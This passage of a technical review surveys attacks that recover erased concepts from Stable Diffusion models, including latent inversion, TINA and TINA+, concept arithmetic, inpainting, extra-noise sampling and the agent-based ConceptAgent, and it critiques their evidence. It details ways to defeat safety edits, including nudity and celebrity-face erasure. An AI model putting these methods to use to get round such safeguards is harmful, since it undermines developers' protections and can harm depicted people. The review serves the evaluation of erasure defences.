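z(t) appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it requires a noise prediction that itself depends on z(t). DDIM inversion instead uses the prediction from the previous latent, ε(z(t−1), t−1). Neighbouring latents are very similar, so the error in each step is small, but the errors accumulate. After 50 steps, the final latent may regenerate the picture's layout but lose much of its detail.

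Plain DDIM inversion is training-free, but some of the more accurate versions are optimisation attacks.

### Latents that reproduce erased images

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, CVPR 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model that has successfully erased a concept should have no latent that is both likely as starting noise and able to produce a good image of the concept. It tests nine erasure methods on six concepts (churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, nudity, Van Gogh's style and the tench, a freshwater fish), though most methods were tested on only some of them. All the models were edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

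They inverted each picture with ReNoise, which repeats and refines each backward step, and gave the model the picture's caption. They scored the regenerated pictures by PSNR, which measures in decibels how closely the pixels match the original. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller.

The average PSNR ranged from about 27 dB for Van Gogh's style to 34 dB for nudity. Fine texture such as brushstrokes and bricks lowered it. Erasure made practically no difference on this test. The appendix of the first version, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), compares the erased models with the original, and their PSNR differs by less than 0.4 dB for every concept and method. A classifier found the tench in 78% of the pictures from the ESD model, the same share as for the original.

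#### How likely the latents are

A sampler normally starts from random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses k = 16,384 of them. The negative log-likelihood of a latent z is then

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · ‖z‖²

The NLL depends only on the latent's length, ‖z‖. For random noise it is about 23,300, with a standard deviation of about 91. The most likely latent is all zeros, and the model generates poor images from it, so an NLL below that of random noise isn't better.

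Rusanovsky and colleagues found these values hard to interpret alone, so they built a ratio. They measured how far the NLLs of the erased-concept latents lie from those of random noise, and divided this by the same distance for latents of ordinary COCO photographs. A ratio near 1 means pictures of the concept are about as likely as the COCO photographs. For a well-erased concept the ratio should be far higher, and they use 43 as an illustration.

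The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes under ESD. The original model already had a ratio of 2.17 for parachutes, so most of that distance is not due to erasure. For the tench, every method except Scissorhands, a general unlearning method, gave a ratio well below 1.

However, "likely" is relative here. On a model from which the unlearning method EraseDiff had removed nudity, the latents had an average NLL of about 24,400 for the erased concept and 24,900 for the COCO photographs. These are roughly 12 and 18 standard deviations above random noise, so a user drawing noise at random would never get such a latent. EraseDiff is an extreme case, and the distances were much smaller for most other methods. Still, the ratio shows only that erased images are no harder to reach by inversion than other images, not that anyone would reach them by accident.

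#### Many latents for one image

The same picture can also come from several quite different starting latents. To find them, Rusanovsky and colleagues used the decoder, which turns many slightly different finished latents into nearly the same picture. They took the latent of an unrelated COCO photograph, adjusted it for 3,000 steps until it decoded to the target picture, and then inverted the result through the erased model. They did this with ten photographs for each of five target pictures per concept.

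The average cosine distance between the resulting latents was about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the concept. The distance would be 0 for identical latents and about 1 for unrelated noise. The reconstructions were somewhat worse than before, at roughly 23 dB for churches and Van Gogh's style, near 24 dB for garbage trucks, and 27 to 30 dB for the other smooth-textured concepts and the tench.

Rusanovsky and colleagues noticed that the new latents all lie at almost the same distance from the picture's first latent, as if on a sphere around it. In one case the average distance was 152, with a standard deviation under 3. This follows from the figures already reported, because latents of normal length with a cosine distance of about 0.7 must be about 151 apart in Euclidean distance.

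They suggest that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because so many latents lead to it. This seems right as a warning to developers, since blocking one latent would leave the others. But it adds little evidence about what erasure failed to remove, because the spread of latents begins in the decoder, which these erasure methods don't edit, and the original model's latents were just as far apart.

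In a last test, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, inverted the scrambled picture through a church-erased model, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. A classifier no longer labelled the result a church, but the CLIP score for "church" had fallen only from 0.32 to 0.29. The regenerated picture matched the scrambled one at only 15 dB, which they take as a sign that the method responds to implausible inputs. But the result also means that inversion can recover a rough likeness of a picture unlike almost anything the model was trained to generate.

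### TINA and the empty prompt

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINA*, also a CVPR paper, that inversion should not use text. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to the prompt, so the edit interferes with an inversion that uses the caption. TINA uses an empty prompt both to find the latent and to regenerate the image. The two predictions subtracted in the guidance formula are then identical, so their difference is zero and the guidance scale of 7.5 in their settings has no effect.

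Plain inversion with an empty prompt kept the layout of a Van Gogh picture but blurred the brushwork. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the approximation in DDIM inversion, whose errors they say build up faster without text to constrain the predictions. TINA therefore goes back to the exact equation. At each step it takes the usual DDIM estimate of z(t) and adjusts it by gradient descent until the two sides agree:

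minimise over z(t): ‖A · z(t−1) + B · ε(z(t), t, ∅) − z(t)‖²

TINA makes 25 adjustments at each of 50 steps, for a total of 1,250 gradient steps per picture. It is therefore an optimisation attack, even though it doesn't learn a word or change any weights. Unlike plain inversion, it needs gradients from the erased model.

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the target images. This may make them easier to invert than photographs, because they came from a model closely related to the erased one. Xiang and colleagues compared TINA with Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion on all three concepts. For nudity, they also included Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, an attack with a published set of 1,000 adversarial prompts. The table shows TINA's success rate beside that of the best other attack in each case.

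| Erasure method | Tench, TINA | Tench, best other | Van Gogh, TINA | Van Gogh, best other | Nudity, TINA | Nudity, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 70% | 46% | 70% | 32% | 82% | 76% |
| Forget-Me-Not | – | – | 72% | 56% | 98% | 98% |
| Ablating Concepts | – | – | 74% | 77% | – | – |
| UCE | – | – | – | – | 82% | 79% |
| MACE | – | – | 72% | 56% | 93% | 82% |
| SPM | – | – | 80% | 88% | – | – |
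| RECE | – | – | 74% | 64% | 80% | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | – | – | 70% | 44% | 79% | 77% |
| SalUn | 72% | 58% | – | – | 71% | 15% |
| EraseDiff | 68% | 34% | – | – | – | – |
| Scissorhands | 78% | 6% | – | – | – | – |
| STEREO | 72% | 2% | 44% | 4% | 81% | 25% |

UnlearnDiffAtk beat TINA at recovering Van Gogh's style from models erased with Ablating Concepts and SPM. TINA's advantage is largest where the text attacks fail, especially against STEREO, which is designed to withstand arbitrary embeddings.

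TINA's success rate on the tench varies only from 68% to 78% across five very different erasure methods. If the rate measured how much of the tench each method had left behind, it would probably vary more. All five methods may have left the concept equally intact, or the rate may depend mainly on the quality of the inversion and the classifier, and little on the erasure. The original model's rate would help to decide between these explanations, but the tables don't include it. Rusanovsky and colleagues' classifier found the tench in only 78% of the original model's reconstructions, which suggests that TINA was already near the highest rate it could reach.

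STEREO's erasure of Van Gogh's style is the clear exception, as the regenerated pictures kept the composition but lost the brushwork and colours. Xiang and colleagues think STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style is easier to disturb than an object because it is spread more widely through the network.

#### Does the caption really block inversion?

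An ablation on an ESD model with tench erased supports the need for accurate inversion. Plain text-guided inversion succeeded in 30% of cases, TINA with too few optimisation steps in 46%, and full TINA in 70%. EasyInv, a recent inversion method that doesn't solve the exact equation by gradient descent, reached 24% on the same model with an empty prompt.

The case against using the caption is weaker. Rusanovsky and colleagues supplied captions and still recovered the tench from an ESD model in 78% of cases. Both groups collected their images with the UnlearnDiffAtk protocol, so the tests should be fairly similar. ReNoise inverts more accurately than plain DDIM, which probably explains most of the gap between 30% and 78%. Captioned inversion can evidently work on an erased model if it is accurate enough. An empty prompt is preferable because it tests the model without the part that erasure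 usually edits.

Xiang and colleagues also looked for signs of the concepts inside the erased models. They took 50 recovered latents for each of four objects and plotted both the latents and the U-Net's internal activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. The latents didn't group by object, but the activations did. This is consistent with the erased models retaining features of each object. However, any network generating four different kinds of image might show the same grouping, and the plot includes no comparison with a network that lacks those features.

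### The random network and TINA+

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), the follow-up to TINA, reports a serious problem with the earlier attack. When run on an untrained U-Net with random weights, TINA "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of 50 cases and Taylor Swift's face in 88%. Plain DDIM inversion scored 48% and 86%.

A possible explanation follows from the inversion equation. If the network's predictions are small or barely change from step to step, running the sampler backwards mostly scales down the picture's values, and running it forwards scales them back up. The final "noise" is then a faint copy of the picture, so the latent carries Taylor Swift's face through the whole process even if the network has retained no information about her.

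Xiang and colleagues saw a matching sign in the latents' energy, by which they mean the squared length ‖z(t)‖². In normal diffusion the energy moves from that of the clean picture towards k, the energy of random noise:

expected energy = a(t) · ‖z(0)‖² + (1 − a(t)) · k

On the random network, the energy fell instead of rising. TINA+ adds a penalty against this to TINA's loss. With r(t) for the number of standard deviations by which the energy differs from its expected value,

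penalty = max(0, −r(t) − 10)²

so nothing happens until the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. At the noisy end of the process, that is a shortfall of about 11%. The penalty is one-sided because excess energy wasn't the problem they had observed.

TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where the latents are almost free of noise and the energy score is oversensitive. Instead, it adds the right amount of random noise to the clean latent and starts from there. This change alone reduced the random network's success rate to 28% for Van Gogh's style and 60% for Taylor Swift. Adding the penalty reduced both rates to 0%.

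The control is an improvement, and few attack papers include one like it. But energy also determines Rusanovsky and colleagues' likelihood, so both tests check only a latent's length, not its structure. On the original Stable Diffusion, TINA+ followed almost the same path with and without the penalty, which Xiang and colleagues took as a sign that the penalty doesn't affect valid inversions. The penalty therefore rules out an untrained network but may not distinguish between two trained ones. Xiang and colleagues did not test a trained model that had never learned the concept, which would help show whether a regenerated image proves retained knowledge.

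#### Results on twelve erasure methods

TINA+ was the stronger attack in most comparisons, which covered twelve erasure methods and four tasks: objects, artistic style, celebrity faces and nudity. The paper tests each method on only some of the tasks.

| Task | Erasure methods | TINA+ average | UnlearnDiffAtk average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 8 | 89.5% | 49.8% |
| Parachute | 8 | 88.5% | 56.8% |
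| Garbage truck | 8 | 79.3% | 39.3% |
| Tench | 8 | 75.0% | 32.3% |
| Van Gogh's style | 8 | 66.8% | 46.9% |
| Nudity | 8 | 91.7% | 57.5% |

These averages don't show that the stronger attack depends on the erasure method. Against Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk beat TINA+ on all four objects and reached 100% on three of them, so a prompt is enough when erasure is weak. Against STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk never exceeded 10% on any object, while TINA+ ranged from 66% to 80%.

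The celebrity tests cover only ESD and STEREO. Under ESD, TINA+ and UnlearnDiffAtk both recovered Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert in more than 90% of cases. Under STEREO, all five text attacks scored 0%, while TINA+ reached 94% for Swift, 46% for Musk and 64% for Lambert.

The nudity figures for TINA+ and UnlearnDiffAtk may not be directly comparable, because the two attacks apparently had different test sets. TINA+'s percentages correspond to fractions of 118 pictures and UnlearnDiffAtk's to fractions of 142. The first TINA paper also used 142 pictures and reported 81% against STEREO. The new paper reports 97%, and at least part of that rise may come from the change of pictures.

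Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them for 42 of 50 target pictures.

They conclude that "severing text-image links is insufficient to truly remove the underlying visual knowledge". In their account, erasure cuts the connection between the word and the picture, but knowledge of the picture's content stays in the weights. The first paper claims that TINA's success proves this. The second refers to stronger evidence and says that existing methods may obscure the knowledge, which is about the strongest claim that results with such a control can support.

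### What the experiments show about new images

An attacker who inverts a photograph of a golf ball on wet grass gets back the picture they started with. Most people would want to recover a golf ball in a scene they didn't supply, and a successful reconstruction is poor evidence that the erased model can generate one.

A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture itself, so it has room for the whole picture. The model therefore doesn't have to supply most of the content when it returns the picture a latent came from. A word learned by textual inversion has only 768 numbers and is used with fresh random noise each time. If such a word produces images of golf balls from many different starting points, the model must be supplying most of what appears in them.

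The many latents for one image don't help here either, because they all produce the same picture with small differences in background texture or sharpness. A better test would be to keep the recovered latent and change the prompt, or to mix the latents of two pictures, and then check whether a recognisable golf ball still appears in a new scene.

The nearest thing to such a test is IVO, an attack that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *The Illusion of Forgetting*. They object that Rusanovsky and colleagues' method can generate an image only if the attacker already has it. IVO also begins with DDIM inversion of a reference picture, but then optimises the latent while the concept's prompt is active. One part of its loss makes the erased model's prediction under the prompt match the original model's. The other part keeps the prediction under an empty prompt close to the original model's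 prediction from the reference picture's latent. IVO stores the latents that work and reuses them in later attacks, so one reference picture may produce more than one output.

With parachutes erased, IVO succeeded in 62% of cases against RECE, 74% against AdvUnlearn, 90% against SalUn and 100% against ESD, Forget-Me-Not and SPM. This is better evidence that the attack produces new images, because the prompt helps determine the output. But the second part of the loss is designed to keep the latent near the reference. The attacker also needs the weights of both models. Li and colleagues check output quality with the CLIP score and a distance between sets of images, neither of which measures how much an output differs from the reference image.

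For someone who wants new images, the most useful comparison in *TINA+* may be with Concept Inversion, which starts from fresh noise. On the ESD model, Concept Inversion recovered the tench in 40% of images, compared with 64% for TINA+. On the STEREO model, it recovered the tench in 2%, compared with 66% for TINA+. STEREO had therefore almost stopped Concept Inversion's learned word from producing new pictures of a tench, though the model could still return most of the tench pictures it was given.

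## Training-free changes to the sampling process

Most of the attacks described so far run a search or gradient descent before they produce an image. Several other techniques change only the sampling procedure and need no optimisation. They combine several prompts, switch the prompt or the model partway through sampling, supply part of an image, or add extra noise. All need little compute, but few would work if the user could only enter a text prompt.

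### Concept arithmetic

Classifier-free guidance can take more than one prompt. Each prompt c makes its own difference to the noise prediction,

g(c) = ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)

and the sampler can add up several of these terms, each with a sign d of +1 or −1:

guided ε = ε(z, t, ∅) + w · Σ d · g(c)

This is called compositional inference. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, use it to rebuild the term that erasure has spoiled. They rely on the observation that these terms often add up in the same way as their meanings, so that g("sports car") is roughly g("car") + g("fast"). If a developer has erased zebras, g("zebra") no longer works. But the erasure method constrained the model only at "zebra" and perhaps a few neighbouring concepts. The attacker therefore takes a detour through something unrelated, such as a cake:

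g("a cake in the shape of zebra") − g("a cake")

If the terms are additive, the cake cancels out and the zebra remains. The attacker adds this difference to the term for an ordinary prompt, such as "zebra standing in the field", and generates the image as usual. The tests use the same cake template for golf balls and every other object. Petsiuk and Saenko prefer "in the shape of" to "a cake and a zebra" because they want the combined prompt to be mostly about cake and as far as possible from the erased concept.

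Their theoretical argument describes the erased model's term as a mixture. With g_old for the original model's term and y for the output that the erasure method trained the model to give for the erased concept,

g(c) = λ(c) · y + (1 − λ(c)) · g_old(c)

They assume that λ is close to 1 at "zebra" and decays exponentially with distance from it. If the detour is far enough away, λ is almost 0 in both cake prompts, and their difference approaches g_old("zebra").

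This is a useful illustration but a weak proof. An edit can push a noise prediction in thousands of directions, but the mixture allows only one, towards y. The two conditions also conflict. The zebra-shaped cake has to be far enough from "zebra" to escape the erasure, yet close enough in meaning that subtracting a cake leaves a zebra. The proof lets the distance go to infinity, which is impossible with a real prompt. Petsiuk and Saenko claim additivity only for some concepts.

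They also tried two variations. One adds up three detours (a cake, a piece of writing and a song) to strengthen the signal. The other is for erasure methods that replace the concept with a known substitute, such as a horse for a zebra, and subtracts the substitute. If the erasure left "horse" alone, the mixture formula gives

g("zebra") − g("horse") = (1 − λ("zebra")) · [g_old("zebra") − g_old("horse")]

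So the erasure shrinks this difference without changing its direction, and a larger weight can compensate unless λ is exactly 1. This variation works badly when the substitute includes the erased concept, as "robot" includes R2-D2, because subtracting robots also removes R2-D2. Petsiuk and Saenko therefore recommend that developers use such broad substitutes.

#### Results

The object tests covered fifteen objects and characters, with twenty prompts each and five seeds per prompt, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models edited with Ablating Concepts, ESD-u and UCE. Petsiuk and Saenko counted the images whose CLIP score for the concept exceeded a given percentile of the original model's scores, so about 50% of the original model's images exceed the 50th percentile.

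The attacks raised this rate at every percentile. They worked best against Ablating Concepts with its default 100 training steps, and less well when the researchers doubled the training. They were less effective against ESD-u and UCE, but still raised the rates several times over or, in some cases, from zero. Those two methods also did more damage to concepts they weren't meant to erase. For example, after ESD-u had erased R2-D2, the model often failed to draw C-3PO.

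CLIP is a doubtful measure of success for this attack. An image of a cake with zebra stripes may score well for "zebra" without containing a zebra. CLIP also responds to words written in a picture, so the detour through writing could raise the score by putting the word "zebra" on a sign. Thirteen of the fifteen concepts are ImageNet classes, so an ImageNet classifier would have been an easy second check for those.

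In the nudity tests, some of the attacked models produced more detections than the original model. As with BEAP, the inputs partly explain this, because some of these attacks add more explicit terms to the guidance.

Concept arithmetic doesn't require access to weights, gradients or latents, but the attacker must be able to enter several prompts with positive and negative signs. Petsiuk and Saenko call the attack black-box because Midjourney and Stability AI offer multi-prompt features. That description is accurate if the service combines noise predictions as the formula assumes, which a user can't easily check. The prompts also still contain the erased concept's name, so a simple word filter would catch them.

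#### The entanglement objection

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), who introduce a rival attack called ConceptAgent in *Whispers in the Noise*, object that arithmetic treats concepts as independent when diffusion models represent them in a highly entangled form. The objection has some merit, because a model asked for a zebra-shaped cake may draw striped icing, and subtracting a plain cake won't turn the icing into fur.

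The source they cite for entanglement doesn't really support the objection, though. *LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, is about fine-tuning an erased model to restore several concepts at once. It argues that the training gradients of two concepts are generally not at right angles, so training on one concept also affects the other, and it calls this a general observation rather than a strict guarantee. But concept arithmetic doesn't need right angles, because the terms for "zebra" and "horse" could overlap heavily and still add up correctly. The matter would be settled by measuring directly, on the original model, how far g("a cake in the shape of zebra") − g("a cake") lies from g("zebra").

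*Whispers in the Noise* also compares ConceptAgent with a training-free baseline called ARC, which gave poorer images and less stable recovery on four concepts erased with UCE. Petsiuk and Saenko coined "ARC", short for "arithmetics in concept space", for their own attacks, but Sun and colleagues attribute the baseline to a different paper, by Ada Görgün, Fawaz Sammani and others, on switching prompts. Sun and colleagues describe ARC as a black-box method whose assumptions fail because concepts are entangled, and they make the same criticism of concept arithmetic. The citation is therefore probably a mistake, and the ARC results are probably for concept arithmetic.

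### Switching the prompt partway through

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) used prompt switching for a different purpose, to find out when a concept becomes fixed during generation. Their method, PCI, starts with a neutral prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switches at a chosen step to the same prompt with a concept added, such as "old". A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished image is old. Repeating this for every step and many seeds gives the probability that a concept added at a given step will appear in the image.

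The PCI experiments covered about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models that had not undergone erasure. Style, weather, season and time of day became fixed early, age and gender around the middle, and accessories later. In Stable Diffusion XL, switching the prompt with about 41% of the sampling process left still added an accessory half the time. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added earlier than common ones, such as a cat in a living room.

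PCI can also be used to edit images. Switching to the new prompt later preserves more of the original picture but produces the requested change less reliably. With the switch at the point where insertion succeeds half the time, PCI beat two existing editing methods on all three of the paper's CLIP-based measures: preservation of the picture, match to the new prompt and direction of the change.

The problem with using PCI as a recovery attack is that switching from "a tennis ball" to "a golf ball" can work only if the second prompt still steers the model, and erasure has removed that effect. An attacker could switch to a description that avoids the name, but any recovery would then be due mostly to the description rather than the switch. PCI also requires a sampler that accepts a new prompt mid-run, though it does not require access to the weights.

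The timing results are still relevant to erasure. If the prompt matters most in the early steps, an erasure that works through the prompt also has most of its effect then, and starting from a partly denoised image may bypass it.

### Starting from part of a picture

#### Diffusion completion

Lu and colleagues test this directly with diffusion completion, in which the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the erased model runs the rest. The erased model therefore only has to continue an image of the erased concept, such as a golf ball, that the original model has started.

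When the original model generated the whole image, a classifier recognised the object in 78.0% of images. The UCE model produced the object in 4.4% of images from plain prompts, but this rose to 42.7% when the original model ran the first 5 steps and 62.1% when it ran the first 10. For a model that had the object erased by gradient ascent, the rates were only 1.1% after 5 steps and 3.2% after 10.

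The UCE rates are probably high because Lu and colleagues mapped the erased concept to an empty prompt. The concept's name then adds little or no guidance, and the model keeps denoising whatever picture it received. ESD's training instead pushes predictions away from the concept, and the ESD-u model reached a lower rate of 36.9% after 10 steps.

The first 10 steps seem to strongly influence whether the concept appears, but the second model can still change the outcome. Sun and colleagues ran the original model under the concept's prompt for the early part of the process and continued with no text, and the concept still appeared. It didn't come back when they ran the erased model first and the original model second. They show example images for both cases but give no success rates. The gradient-ascent result shows that the second model also matters, since that model received the same kind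 of partly formed object as the UCE model and almost never finished it. Some of that may be general damage, as the gradient-ascent model drew unerased concepts recognisably in only 52.2% of images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

Diffusion completion requires the original model as well as a way to insert a latent. Anyone who has the original model can already use it to generate golf balls, so the technique is useful for testing an erasure but not as an attack.

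#### The inpainting probe

The inpainting probe hides part of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill the gap. Inpainting commonly overwrites the visible part of the latent at each step with a suitably noised copy of the real picture, so the model generates only the gap. Lu and colleagues covered the centre of each 512-pixel-wide picture with a 225-pixel square, about 19% of its area.

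One of their two measures used a classifier, and its figures are hard to interpret. Given the whole picture, the classifier recognised the object in 77.7% of cases for the original model and in 61.7% to 69.1% for the seven erased ones. But 81% of each picture was visible from the beginning. A classifier may well recognise a church from its roof and walls alone, so these rates could be high even if every model had filled the gap with plain grey. Running the classifier on pictures with the gap left blank would have shown how much the filling contributed.

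The CLIP scores are more informative because Lu and colleagues calculated them only inside the gap. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector trains a model towards the concept and then moves the weights the opposite way. It resisted learned embeddings well but could still fill in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

In such a test, the visible part of the image reveals a lot about the erased concept. The model can continue the style of the brushstrokes around the gap, or copy a golf ball's dimples from its visible edge. A harder test would cover the entire ball and leave only the tee and the grass.

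Inpainting may be the easiest technique in this section to try on a hosted service. It needs a picture of the concept and an editor that accepts a mask, but no control of the sampler. As with latent inversion, the drawback is that the attacker already had most of the recovered picture.

### Adding noise at every step

The noise-based probe needs neither an image nor the original model. A workshop paper by Bau, Hegde, Cohen and others presents the idea as a training-free "Noising Attack".

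DDIM also has a general form in which each step puts in some fresh random noise of size σ. Lu and colleagues add a noise scale η:

z(t−1) = √a(t−1) · clean guess + √|1 − a(t−1) − η · σ²| · ε + η · σ · fresh noise

Normally η lies between 0, which gives deterministic sampling, and 1, which gives about as much randomness as the DDPM sampler. The probe uses values from 1.0 to 1.85. With η above 1, the expression under the second root can become negative, so Lu and colleagues take its absolute value. They set the upper limit by eye because images became too noisy above it.

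The formula explains why there is a limit. If ε behaves like ordinary random noise and the root's contents are positive, the two noise terms together have a variance of

1 − a(t−1) + η · (η − 1) · σ²

At η = 1 the last part is zero, and the latent has the amount of noise that the network was trained on at that step. At η = 1.85 there is an excess of about 1.6σ², so the network has to denoise a latent noisier than any it was trained on at that step. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that the added noise gives a non-zero probability of recovering the concept if traces of it remain.

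The main text gives seven values of η, but the appendix lists six and combines each with four small extra multipliers between 1.00 and 1.04. CLIP therefore selects the best of 24 images per prompt.

#### The comparison with ordinary samplers

Lu and colleagues compared the probe with two ordinary random samplers on three erased models. They report that deterministic DDIM produces the erased concept close to 0% of the time.

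| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM with η = 1 | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DDPM | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Noise-based probe | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

The two ordinary samplers give similar results, as expected, because DDIM with η = 1 is essentially DDPM. Both do surprisingly well. On the UCE model, switching from deterministic to ordinary random sampling accounts for most of the recovery, and the probe's extra noise adds less than four percentage points. But on the ESD-u model, the probe doubles the rate.

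Even that doubling may come partly or entirely from selecting the best image rather than from the noise. The paper describes selecting from 24 images only for the probe, and the ordinary samplers may have had just one attempt per prompt.

However, selection alone should have helped far more than it did. If a single DDPM image from the ESD-u model succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of 24 independent images should succeed about 96% of the time, but the probe reached only 27.7%. The attempts for one prompt may mostly succeed or fail together, the extra noise may spoil many of them, or CLIP may select images that the classifier rejects. Running DDPM with the same 24 attempts and selection would separate these explanations.

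The CLIP scores don't help settle the question, because selecting by CLIP raises them by design. The paper also reports two different CLIP scores for the probe on UCE, 30.65 in this comparison and 27.8 in its main results, although the accuracy is 21.9% in both.

The final NeurIPS version adds a fourth kind of probe, according to the project page by Lu and colleagues. This probe is not training-free, because it steers each denoising step with the gradient of a small classifier trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents.

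The noise-based probe needs a modified sampling loop, which a hosted generator is unlikely to allow. Many image-generation tools do let the user pick a sampler from a menu, however, and on these three models choosing ordinary random sampling was enough to bring the concept back in 13% to 21% of images. A developer who tests an erasure only with deterministic DDIM could miss this.

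## ConceptAgent and recovery from a look-alike starting image

Diffusion completion recovers golf balls from a UCE model by using the original model to generate the early stage of each image. An attacker who has only the erased model can't do that, but a much cruder starting image may be enough. *Whispers in the Noise* (Sun et al., May 2026) introduces ConceptAgent, a training-free attack that needs no photograph of the concept. It starts the erased model from a coloured shape that roughly resembles the concept, with so much noise added that the model has to generate the details. Averaged over four erased concepts, ConceptAgent recovered the concept in 75% to 84% of images, depending on the erasure method and the language model that ran the attack.

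Sun and colleagues use theorems and a model-switching test to argue that erasure mainly disrupts early sampling, before the network relies more on the latent than on the prompt. Starting partway through, from a latent that already contains a suitable shape, would avoid much of that disruption.

### From a white disc to a golf ball

ConceptAgent divides the work among four agents, which are roles for a multimodal language model (one that accepts images as well as text) equipped with ordinary image tools.

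The pipeline starts with surrogate concepts, which look like the erased concept in shape or colour but which the developer did not erase. For a golf ball, a ping-pong ball or an egg would probably do. ConceptAgent turns each surrogate into a coloured silhouette, which for a ping-pong ball is little more than a white disc. It then adds noise to the silhouette's latent up to some step t, using the same mixture as in training:

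z(t) = √a(t) · silhouette + √(1 − a(t)) · noise

How much of the disc survives depends on the noise schedule. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the schedule that Stable Diffusion uses over its 1,000 training steps:

β(t) = [√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i]², with i = (t − 1) / 999

Here β(t) is the variance of the noise that step t adds, and a(t) is the product of 1 − β over all steps up to t. ConceptAgent samples in 100 steps. If these are spread evenly over the 1,000, the weights are as follows.

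| Noise level | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Step 35 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Step 70 of 100 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Last training step | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are calculated from the schedule, not taken from Sun and colleagues. The last row is the value Lin and colleagues report, rounded.

If step 70 is the noise level for the silhouette, the disc is faint but still easy to detect, because averaging over its area removes most of the noise and keeps the disc's difference from the background. The latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and a disc half as wide as the picture covers about 800 of them. If the disc differs from its background by one unit in every cell, noising reduces that difference to 0.29, while the noise in an average over 800 cells is only about 0.96 / √800 = 0.03. The noisy latent still shows clearly where the disc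 is and roughly what colour it has. A feature one or two cells wide, such as a mark on the ball, would mostly disappear.

Lin and colleagues provide some independent evidence that Stable Diffusion responds to faint signals of this kind. The training noise schedule never quite reaches pure noise, so a trace of the picture's overall brightness and colour remains even at the last step, and the network learns to rely on it. Generation starts from noise that averages zero, so the model produces pictures of medium brightness even when prompted for solid black. The coarse content of the starting latent therefore overrides the prompt even in an unedited model. At step 70, the disc is about four times as strong as the trace left at the last training step.

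The Guesser agent then has the erased model denoise the disc, under a prompt that belongs to that particular silhouette. Each step follows DDPM, the ordinary random sampler:

z(t−1) = [z(t) − β(t) / √(1 − a(t)) · ε] / √(1 − β(t)) + σ(t) · fresh noise

The bracket removes part of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a little new noise of size σ(t). If the attack works, the disc becomes a golf ball by the end. The disc had no dimples, so they must have come from the model. A segmentation program called SAM 3 cuts the ball out of the finished picture.

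The erased model generates backgrounds for the ball from separate prompts, and the Director agent chooses a size and position for the ball and pastes it in. Because a pasted ball has hard edges and no proper shadow, the Director writes three prompts about lighting, shadows, overlap and contact with the ground. It adds noise to the composite up to step 35 and has the erased model denoise it under each prompt. At that level the picture and the noise have about equal weight, which keeps the composition but blurs the joins. The noise probably also blurs some of the dimples, so the erased model has to redraw them.

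Finally, the Referee agent scores all 300 candidates (three refinements of each of 100 surrogates) and keeps the best.

Sun and colleagues say that the method "operates a single inference pass", which is hard to reconcile with this procedure. Every finished image needs at least three runs of the erased model, for the ball, the background and the refinement. A full set of 300 candidates takes 500 runs. When the silhouettes start at step 70, these runs use as many denoising steps as generating 275 ordinary images.

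### Results on three erased models

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four concepts: golf ball, tench, garbage truck and pistol. Sun and colleagues erased the concepts with UCE, RECE and SPEED, then generated 200 images per concept and counted those in which a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the concept. The rates below are with GPT-5 as the language model.

| Model | Golf ball | Tench | Garbage truck | Pistol | Average |
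|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| UCE, no attack | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| UCE, attack | 79.5% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 98.0% | 83.6% |
| RECE, no attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RECE, attack | 77.0% | 72.0% | 67.0% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| SPEED, no attack | 31.0% | 45.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 21.9% |
| SPEED, attack | 75.5% | 67.5% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 76.9% |

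Like the classifier results, the CLIP scores show that the attack had a large effect. The average score was 31.46 for the original model. For the erased models, it was between 18.57 and 20.06 without the attack and between 29.28 and 29.73 with it.

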